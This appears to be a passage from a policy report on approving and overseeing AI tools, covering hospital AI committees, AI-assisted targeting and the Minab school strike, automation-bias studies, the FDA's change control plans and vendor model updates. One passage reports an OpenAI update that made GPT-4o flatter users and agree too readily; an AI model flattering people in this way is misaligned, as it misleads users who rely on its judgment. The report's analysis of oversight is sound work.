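Medicine also separates approving a tool from deciding to rely on it. After a hospital buys an authorised device, the hospital decides which departments may use it, and a clinician decides what to do for each patient. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, advised in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that doctors who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations.

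Hospitals already have a model for the middle step in the pharmacy committee. It decides which medicines a hospital stocks and may restrict a dangerous one to certain wards, while doctors decide which patients receive it. A committee for AI tools can work the same way, for example by restricting note summaries to scheduled appointments.

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, including military ones, published guidance on such committees in September 2025. It wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers seven areas:

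- governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- confidential reporting of safety problems
- risk and bias
- staff training

The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy. It helps the hospital director mainly by calling for a formal structure with suitable expertise, which makes it harder for a tool to come into use in the emergency department just because one nurse found it useful.

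A clinician usually has more freedom than a staff officer to ignore a tool. If a tool ranks patients and a nurse thinks the ninth looks worse than the first, she has a professional duty to act on that. An officer whose commander has told the staff to work from a tool's ranking may need permission to depart from it. Whoever approves the tool should therefore also decide who can overrule it and how quickly.

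### Maven and the Minab school strike

The war in Iran has tested the idea that a human remains responsible when AI helps choose targets. The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data and helps military staff find, rank and assign targets. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

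On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people were killed, including scores of young children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that 123 children were killed, though the two figures may count different groups. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) called the strike the worst case of civilian harm from US operations in decades.

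#### What journalists have reported

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so almost everything known publicly about the cause comes from the press. The New York Times reported early on, citing officials, that investigators held the United States responsible. The school seems to have entered the target list as part of a military site. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff would normally have added the neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound to a list that the military had built up over decades. Military lawyers would have examined it, and human reviewers would have looked again in the last day or two before the strike. Former officials told Semafor that anyone who had recognized a school would have removed it from the list.

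Later reports explain why nobody did. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military missed an analyst's note that the site was a school, and that its targeting databases had known flaws. In September, Outlook India reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed.

The role of Anthropic's Claude is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that doesn't show that Claude proposed this target. An analysis in heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part. Both accounts can be true if Maven passed along an old record that people had failed to correct, while Claude did other work on the same platform.

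#### What the companies and the Pentagon say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. Both companies have an obvious interest in the answer, but Amodei's uncertainty may well be genuine, because the customer holds the records of a classified mission.

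Central Command declined in March to say whether AI was involved in the Iran school strike, citing the investigation. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that Congress was pressing the Pentagon to publish the results. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had held up a related intelligence review. The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

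#### Did human responsibility work?

The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This principle is sound because nobody can discipline a program. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) defends a version of it. She recalls a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The military has made terrible mistakes without language models, and blaming them can protect the people who neglected an old database.

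Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about a strike other than the one in the title, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. If so, investigators can name the officer who approved a target but may be unable to establish what the software showed that officer. Without that information, they can't tell a careless decision from a reasonable one based on a bad recommendation. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of target selection would help if it covers advisory software as well as weapons.

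Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Speed is the clearest example. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The number of teams is not public, but if 20 worked in parallel, each would have about 29 minutes per target. That might be enough for a site that lawyers examined last month and far too little for one that nobody has checked in years.

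More software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing each target with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. For this error, that simple check could have helped more than another human approval.

### How often people catch a machine's mistake

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", a view that experiments support. Oliverio reported that the person who presses the button may lack the time, information or standing to disagree.

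Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated about 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent. The radiologists knew they were in a study and had no patient to examine, so the size of the effect may differ in a clinic. But they were trained specialists looking at the evidence itself, which many approvers do not see.

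A little knowledge of AI may do little to prevent over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or a machine. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a bit more, then leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Most participants were not soldiers, but a buyer should be wary of assuming that a one-hour training course will be enough.

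People can also trust a machine too little. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators bypass systems whose failures nobody has mapped, and a nurse who ignores a correct sepsis warning also does harm. The aim is for people to disagree with the tool when it is wrong.

Reviewers can catch a targeting tool's mistakes only if they have information the tool lacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of mistakes would let 2 through. If they work from the same outdated record as the tool, they might catch none, however conscientious they are. Adding a second reviewer with the same record wouldn't help, but a recent photograph would.

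For the same reason, Maven's published accuracy figures do little to explain the failure at Minab. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data from a 2024 report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The figures are old, and they measure how well Maven and the analysts recognised objects. At Minab, people and software reportedly had the wrong information about a building they could locate.

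### What a civilian buyer can copy

A county government or an insurer can separate the same decisions, even though it has no commanders. Its security officer accepts the risk of connecting the model. The head of the department that will use the model decides whether it is good enough for one stated task. A caseworker decides whether to follow its output in a particular case. Each one-page approval should record the approver's name, the date and the evidence they saw. The security officer should also state on theirs that nobody has checked the model's answers.

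The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons is also worth copying, because an organisation will sometimes need to skip a test and should have a procedure for doing so. The person who grants the exception should record the reason and an end date, and tell somebody outside the project, such as an auditor or the board. No exception should waive legal duties. The Barrier Removal Board is harder to recommend to a small organisation, where the people who want the tool are often the same people who would waive its tests.

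The buyer needs to test human review separately, which it can do by slipping 50 known errors into ordinary work over a month and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch 40, their true catch rate is probably between about 66 and 90 percent. A county that uses a model to sort benefit claims could then estimate how many wrongful rejections its caseworkers will miss, and decide whether that number is acceptable. Someone has to remove the planted errors before they affect a real claimant, and the staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

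The buyer should also save the model's input, output and version, along with what the person did next. In the hospital's emergency department, that record would show whether the nurse saw the sepsis patient at the bottom of the list and agreed with the ranking, or moved the patient up and found no doctor free.

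## The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The hospital records the model's version because everyone who approved the triage tool relied on tests of that version. When the software changes, someone has to decide whether those tests still apply. For medical devices, the FDA normally decides by reviewing the changed product. Since 2022 the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

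### When a change needs a new submission

Under the ordinary rule, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as one in design, material or energy source. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. According to the FDA's guidance on PCCPs, the manufacturer first judges whether a change requires a new submission. It only has to document smaller changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake on a screen.

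This works for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but less well for software that learns from data, because retraining can alter the result for any patient. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes such software as a poor fit for the existing rules on modifications. Reviews of some AI devices have taken more than a year, so a manufacturer that retrained every three months could have four new versions waiting before the FDA decided on the first.

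Manufacturers usually avoid the problem by not changing the software. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after it goes on sale, AI devices on the market are generally locked. But locked software can still perform worse over time, for example if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating older patients.

### Section 515C and the guidance

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The section applies to all medical devices, not just those that use AI. It doesn't mention the De Novo route, but the FDA uses separate powers to authorize plans there too. The FDA may require a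 plan to include labeling, performance requirements, and notification if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

The FDA's draft guidance of April 2023 covered only machine learning. The final version, issued on 4 December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, covers all AI-enabled devices. Neither version is binding. The FDA is also working on a separate guidance for devices in general, which is on its 2026 priority list, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

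The reissue seems to have changed little of substance. The FDA's web page for the August version lists no changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a document with the same three parts, flowchart and six example scenarios as the December version, on the same pages. The December version took its definition of AI from a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked before the reissue, so the FDA may mainly have been updating such references.

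### What goes into a plan

The FDA reviews the plan with the device and must find that the device would still meet the legal standard after each planned change. If the manufacturer can't fix a weak plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission.

#### Description of modifications

The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make, with the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "improve the model over time" would be too vague, but "retrain on new data from the same sensors to reduce false alarms" could qualify.

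The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether updates will install automatically or involve a person. Some changes apply to every device on the market, and others adapt the device to one hospital or patient. For a local change, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify it. The FDA will consider fully automatic updates but treats them as more complex, and suggests manufacturers set firm limits on how far the software may change itself.

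#### Modification protocol

The protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

*Data management* covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the developers. The test data should represent the patients who will use the device and generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer must also explain its reference standard, which is how it determines the right answer for each case. If doctors decide the answer, for instance, the plan should say how many there are, what qualifications they have and what they do when they disagree.

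The FDA also asks what will happen if the manufacturer uses the same test data repeatedly. Suppose a useless change has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such changes and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

*Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change, what will trigger retraining, and how the manufacturer will avoid overfitting. A trigger might be a certain amount of new data, or a drift in the kind of data the device receives. Overfitting happens when a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold for new patients.

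*Performance evaluation* sets out the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks. The manufacturer must check the qualities it wants to improve and any others that the change might damage. It compares the new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each version could be 3 percentage points less sensitive than the last, a device could pass five updates in a row while its sensitivity fell from 90 percent to 75 percent.

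*Update procedures* cover how the manufacturer will deliver the new version to users, what it will tell them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider cybersecurity checks and a way to return to the previous version.

A table then links each planned change to its methods in all four components, so a reviewer can quickly spot a change that has no test.

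#### Impact assessment

The last part weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the planned tests address those risks. It compares the device after each change alone with the original device, and covers how the changes affect each other and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

Changes that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A manufacturer might retrain an alarm to ignore weak signals, which are often false, and also adapt it to a cheaper sensor that produces weaker signals. The alarm could then miss patients it would have caught after either change alone.

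### Which changes qualify

A planned change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA describes three types that may be suitable:

- better measured performance, usually from retraining on more data of the same kind
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as another manufacturer's scanner
- some changes in use, such as improved performance for a group of patients within the population the FDA already authorised

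The law requires the device to stay within its intended use. The FDA generally wants it to stay within its indications too, because for most new indications, reviewers would find it hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective. An exception might be a change that specifies use with an additional device.

The guidance shows how strictly the FDA applies this limit. In one example, a manufacturer has software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and uses the same images to train it to find collapsed lungs. Although the software finds them with the same sensitivity and specificity, the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan didn't include finding collapsed lungs. In another example, software that examines skin lesions can move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification, but it can't start using heat-sensing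 cameras or giving results directly to patients.

### What the manufacturer tells users

The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labeling that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the data and evidence behind it, and the device's current performance. It should leave out planned changes that have not been released, since users could think they already had them.

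Manufacturers should also consider whether users can read the new labeling before installing an update, and whether they can refuse the update. The guidance doesn't give users a right to refuse, so a hospital that wants one would have to negotiate for it.

### When a change fails its test

If a change fails its acceptance test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA expects the plan to state this explicitly. The manufacturer may not simply lower the pass mark, but it may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause, such as a broken computer, had nothing to do with the plan.

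A manufacturer that still wants the change will probably need a new submission. If it releases a significant change without following the plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court injunction. The manufacturer is not required to make every change in the plan.

A manufacturer has to follow the methods in its plan even when the new software performs well. The guidance gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer retrained it for a group of patients named in the plan, but had to use a different reference standard from the one the plan specified, so the change needed a new submission.

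### A patient monitor, from proposal to release

The clearest example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart tracings, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms, which can lead nurses to ignore real ones. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original software catches 90 percent of unstable episodes and the plan allows that rate to fall by less than 3 percentage points.

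1. The manufacturer describes the change in its original application. It will retrain the model on more data, reduce false alarms by a statistically significant amount, and keep sensitivity within the margin. The FDA authorises the device and the plan together.
2. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer collects new data as the protocol requires, keeps the test cases separate and retrains the model.
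3. It runs the test it promised. False alarms fall from ten per patient per day to six, a significant drop. Out of 1,000 unstable episodes, the original software catches 900 and the new version 895.
4. It updates the labeling with the new performance figures, informs users, files the results in its own records and releases the update. It doesn't send the FDA a new submission.

Whether the small loss of sensitivity is acceptable depends on the size of the test. Suppose the original version caught 35 episodes that the new one missed, and the new one caught 30 that the original missed. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from a loss of about 2.1 points to a gain of 1.1, so the update passes. With the same proportions in only 200 episodes, the measured loss would still be half a point, but the interval would run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3, and the update would fail.

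In another of the guidance's examples, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the original couldn't do. Even though this might save lives, the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new submission, because nobody had agreed how to test predictions under the plan.

Manufacturers have started making updates under predetermined change control plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular patient groups.

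### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent).

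*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers the specialty with the most AI devices. It found 34 radiology devices with a plan by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, but the study of 2024 devices counted 15 in radiology in that year alone. Inconsistent records may explain at least part of the difference, since the FDA's database and the device's public summary didn't match for 9 of the 34 devices, and the researchers had to decide which was right.

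Most of the planned changes in radiology involved retraining on new data, making the software compatible with more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. The guidance encourages modest changes like these.

The low numbers don't necessarily mean the scheme has failed. Plans are optional, some manufacturers may not expect to make significant changes, and many of these devices were already under review or on sale before the final guidance appeared. But Dabek and colleagues see a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

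#### What the public summaries leave out

Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public can learn about each plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they found a list of changes for 90 percent of the plans, a protocol for 83 percent, a notification plan for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. Of the notification plans, 70 percent used changes to the labeling or instructions, but only 33 percent used a notice in the software, which a nurse is much more likely to see than a revised manual.

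The radiology study scored public documentation on an eight-point scale based on the guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining.

### What the scheme assumes

A PCCP replaces a later review with an earlier promise. That is reasonable if four things are true:

1. The manufacturer controls when and how the device changes.
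2. It can describe the change before making it.
3. It has a fixed test that can show whether the changed device is good enough.
4. It answers for the result.

Control over changes comes first because a manufacturer can't promise to test a change that someone else makes without telling it. A company that builds a device on another developer's model may be in that position. The FDA's guidance assumes that the manufacturer can decide what to retrain, hold back a version that fails, and keep records of each step.

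Manufacturers have to describe changes in advance, which favors small improvements. The manufacturer of the patient monitor could predict that more data would reduce false alarms, but it didn't foresee that the model would learn to predict instability. Such surprises are probably more common when developers replace a whole model than when they retrain one for the same narrow task.

A fixed test is easiest to write when each case has a right answer, as when a device checks whether a feeding tube is correctly placed. Summaries and pages of advice have no single correct version. The manufacturer could still measure particular errors in them, such as missed allergies, but the test would cover less of what the device does.

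The manufacturer has to make changes within its quality system, the set of procedures and records that the FDA can inspect, and it faces legal penalties if it departs from the plan. Those penalties give it a reason to follow the plan, which would otherwise be little more than a statement of intent.

### Criticisms and replies

In response to the gaps in public information, the radiology study recommends that the FDA authorise a plan only if the manufacturer reports its monitoring and other controls in a standard form. The FDA already recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. It clarified what labeling and public summaries should include after receiving comments on the draft. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets, and FDA reviewers see the full plan. That is a fair way to protect trade secrets,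 but a summary could still state how far performance may fall before the manufacturer acts, since this would not reveal how the model works.

Other critics worry about cost. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. A small company may struggle to pay for new test data from several hospitals before it has sold anything. FDA officials stressed in the public webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that a plan is optional and that manufacturers can keep applying for each change separately. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues instead that without good plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements that patients need.

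Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience. This is some evidence against the worry about small companies, though the study covered only successful applicants and so left out companies that never tried.

Manufacturers and others also wanted the FDA to allow more kinds of change. The agency added some to the final guidance but kept the limit on intended use, which Congress had written into the law. According to the radiology study, the FDA also recently denied a petition for a 510(k) exemption covering software that helps detect disease on scans, and presented PCCPs as the preferred way to manage later changes.

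A more basic worry is that manufacturers evaluate their own updates. The FDA doesn't check each one before release, and it doesn't intend to review the adequacy of past updates when the manufacturer next applies. If reviewers accept a weak test at the start, the manufacturer can use it to approve several bad updates. The FDA does require the manufacturer to produce and keep the same information it would otherwise have submitted. Inspectors can therefore find a mistake later, but by then patients may already have used the software.

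Grading is even harder if the manufacturer has another AI model do it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no minimum accuracy for an AI judge. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that AI judges should be independent, as human judges should, and that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks after a change. It didn't settle what evidence a change needs if an AI judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change, which would cost more but could catch mistakes the judge and the device share.

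## When the vendor replaces the model

The FDA's process for planned changes works because one company decides on a change, tests it and answers for the result. With a frontier model, the developer usually decides when the model changes, while the buyer knows the task and answers to the people affected. A hospital that tested its triage tool in March could therefore be using a different model by June without having chosen to switch.

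### Four kinds of change

A new version with a new name is the easiest change to handle, because the buyer can see it and often choose when to switch.

A silent update is harder to detect, because the developer changes the model but keeps the name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with some users, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off.

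The software around a model can also change. A supplier may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) or add a safety filter (a separate program that blocks some inputs or answers). If a new filter blocked descriptions of self-harm, a patient who had taken an overdose could be left off the triage list even though the model had not changed.

Finally, the developer can retire a version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT the same day, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Customers whose own software called the older models could keep using them, so a hospital that relies on chat accounts may get less warning than one that has built its own software on the model.

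A replacement model can cause trouble even when it is better. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code itself may have been no worse.

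Those versions are long out of date, so the figures don't apply to today's models, but the formatting problem could easily recur. If a new model adds a friendly sentence above its ranked list, the hospital's software may fail to read the list.

Averages can also hide new mistakes. Suppose a new version gets 30 cases right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right. Its score rises by 10 cases, but the nurses now face 20 mistakes they have never seen. If they learned to double-check young women with chest pain because the old version underrated their risk, that habit may not catch the new version's mistakes.

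### What pinning a version fixes

A buyer can often prevent silent updates by pinning, which means asking for one exact version instead of whichever model the vendor currently offers under the general name. OpenAI, for example, sold GPT-4o both under that name and as dated versions, including one from 6 August 2024.

A buyer can pin a model version only until the seller retires it, and sellers have offered different amounts of notice. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Amazon, whose cloud service resells models from several developers, promised to keep each one for at least 12 months and to give six months' notice before retiring it. Companies can revise such policies, so the buyer should write these terms into its contract.

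A pinned model can still get worse if the systems running it develop faults. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure faults had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A hospital that checked only the version name would not have detected the problem.

A hospital can pin a model most completely by downloading its trained parameters and running it on computers the hospital controls. Nobody else can then update or retire it. But the hospital has to pay for those computers, fix security problems itself and perhaps accept a weaker model. For one narrow task, such as ranking patients in a waiting room, that could be worthwhile.

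### Do the FDA's assumptions hold?

A predetermined change control plan assumes that the manufacturer controls the change, can describe it beforehand, has a fixed test for it, and is responsible for the result.

Buyers mostly lose control over model changes when the developer runs the model. Pinning a version lets the buyer choose when to switch, but only between the new version's release and the old one's retirement. A device maker that builds on another company's model can hardly promise the FDA that it will hold back a new version that fails testing if the version it already uses is about to be retired.

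The buyer can't describe the change in much detail either. A developer might mention better reasoning or coding in its release notes, but it won't explain how the new version ranks a feverish toddler against a man with a broken hip. An FDA plan has to be more specific than "whatever the developer releases next."

The hospital can still keep the rest of the product the same, including the instructions, the patient information it sends and the format of the answer. It can then describe the change as replacing one model in an otherwise identical tool. But it doesn't know what the developer altered inside the model, so it has to retest everything that matters. A manufacturer that has only retrained an alarm on more data from the same sensors has a better idea of what to test.

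The fixed test carries over best to a new version of the model, at least for triage. The hospital knows which past patients turned out to be urgent, so it can score the new version without asking anyone to judge the wording. For summaries, someone has to read the answers again for every new version, which takes 25 hours for 300 summaries at five minutes each.

A fixed test can't catch a fault that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. That is a reason to monitor the new version in use, in addition to testing it.

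The hospital answers to its patients, but a developer that sells a general-purpose model usually has no FDA-authorised plan it could be penalised for breaking. Unless the contract makes it responsible, the developer may have little reason to care whether its update made one hospital's triage worse.

### Waiting for proof or taking the newest

The FDA's default is to keep a device as it is until someone shows that a significant change is acceptable. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 has nearly the opposite default. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", the Department of War (2026) orders its AI office to agree with vendors on a schedule that allows "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

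The memo asks for the ability to deploy new models within 30 days, and for systems whose components the department can swap as fast as the commercial market moves. It doesn't strictly say that every new model must replace the old one everywhere, although it does say the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

#### The argument for speed

The memo describes military AI as a race in which the models improve daily, so a force with old models falls behind. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a related argument in September, saying the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he thinks the lead changes every month or even every week, and that a buyer with one supplier could get stuck with a model that hasn't kept up.

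The Pentagon has also shown that it can replace a model in a large system. Michael said that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven, the targeting platform, had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster. Users' preferences don't show whether the new models make fewer targeting mistakes.

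Delaying an update can also harm patients. Suppose four urgent patients a day come to the emergency department, the current version of the tool catches 92 percent of them, and a new one would catch 95 percent. If the hospital waits 90 days to switch, the tool misses about 11 patients whom the new version would have flagged. But if the new version catches only 89 percent, a hospital that switches without testing it misses about 11 more patients over the same period than if it had kept the current version.

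Newer models are usually better overall, which favors switching quickly. But testing a new triage model for three weeks seems clearly worthwhile. If the new model is better at triage, the delay would mean two or three missed patients, and if it is worse, the test could prevent a mistake that lasts until the next version. For travel claims, the Pentagon may be right to switch first and fix problems later.

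#### Objections to the 30-day target

Kane and Chaudhry accept that the traditional approach of testing once and deploying indefinitely no longer works for models that change constantly. But they object that the strategy set the 30-day target while leaving the method to future guidance.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to revise their procurement processes so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. But the standard assessment framework that Congress required in section 1533 isn't due until June 2027, nearly 17 months after the strategy. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone will coordinate the procurement review with the purchasing guidelines due under section 1533.

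Frequent model replacements also add to testers' workload. If each of the eight vendors cleared for the most highly classified networks released a new version every three months, testers would receive 32 versions a year, or about one every 11 days. Even with only 20 important uses to check, they would have 640 combinations of version and use to test each year.

The department's choice of measures may also matter. According to Air University, Hegseth said deployment speed would be reported monthly and become a benchmark for programs across the department. The strategy also calls for measures of mission impact, which could offset the emphasis on speed if they count mistakes. But a deployment date is much easier to measure, and a manager who is late will have to explain the delay every month.

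The target is easier to defend if "deployed" means available on a shared portal. Under the target's wording, the department could offer a new model to everyone on GenAI.mil within 30 days while the officers who rank intelligence reports keep a pinned version until the new one passes their test.

### The proposed rapid deployment framework

Congress has considered writing the 30-day goal into law. In May 2026 a subcommittee proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" as section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The Pentagon's AI office would have to create a process that aims to deploy AI systems within 30 days after they become publicly available. The process would include standard steps for taking on a vendor, security tests, and reuse of earlier authorization paperwork.

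It would also include a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, which could help a great deal with silent updates if vendors report them. The AI office would measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update systems, and report to Congress each year from 2027 to 2030.

Under the proposal, the framework must comply with all existing test and evaluation requirements. This protects less than it seems to for frontier models, because the Pentagon's AI test manual, as issued, excludes generative AI. The proposal also covers only platforms shared across the department, not systems built for one mission. For example, it would cover GenAI.mil when officers paste intelligence reports into it, but not a tool with its own software that ranks the same reports.

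Section 1513 of the proposal would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about force. The new policies would have to include procedures for quickly fielding a system after a material change to its software, model, data or circumstances, and for operational testing in proportion to the risk.

Neither proposal was law by early December. The House committee approved its defense bill 44 to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. The full House passed it 216 to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report that negotiators could release the final package within days. Until they do, it is unclear whether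 the package will include the framework.

### A change plan for the triage tool

A hospital doesn't have to wait for Congress to write a plan of its own. For the triage tool, it could have five parts.

1. **Pin the version.** The hospital records the exact model, the standing instructions and any filter settings, and changes none of them without running the plan. Each morning it also reruns 50 fixed cases. If something has altered 5 percent of the answers, those cases have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one that changed. For an alteration that affects 1 percent, the chance is only about 39 percent. Models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the staff first need to know how much variation is normal.
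2. **Freeze a private test set.** The hospital takes past waiting rooms, each with one patient who turned out to be urgent, and has doctors settle the right answers before anyone runs the new version. It uses different shifts so that the cases are reasonably independent. Nobody may use these cases to adjust the instructions. The hospital also saves the old version's answers, because it won't be able to produce them again after the version retires.
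3. **Set the margin.** The hospital first defines sensitivity as the share of urgent patients whom the tool puts in the top five places. Fixing the number of places stops a version from scoring well by calling everyone urgent. To pass, a new version must show that its sensitivity is no more than 3 percentage points below the old one's.
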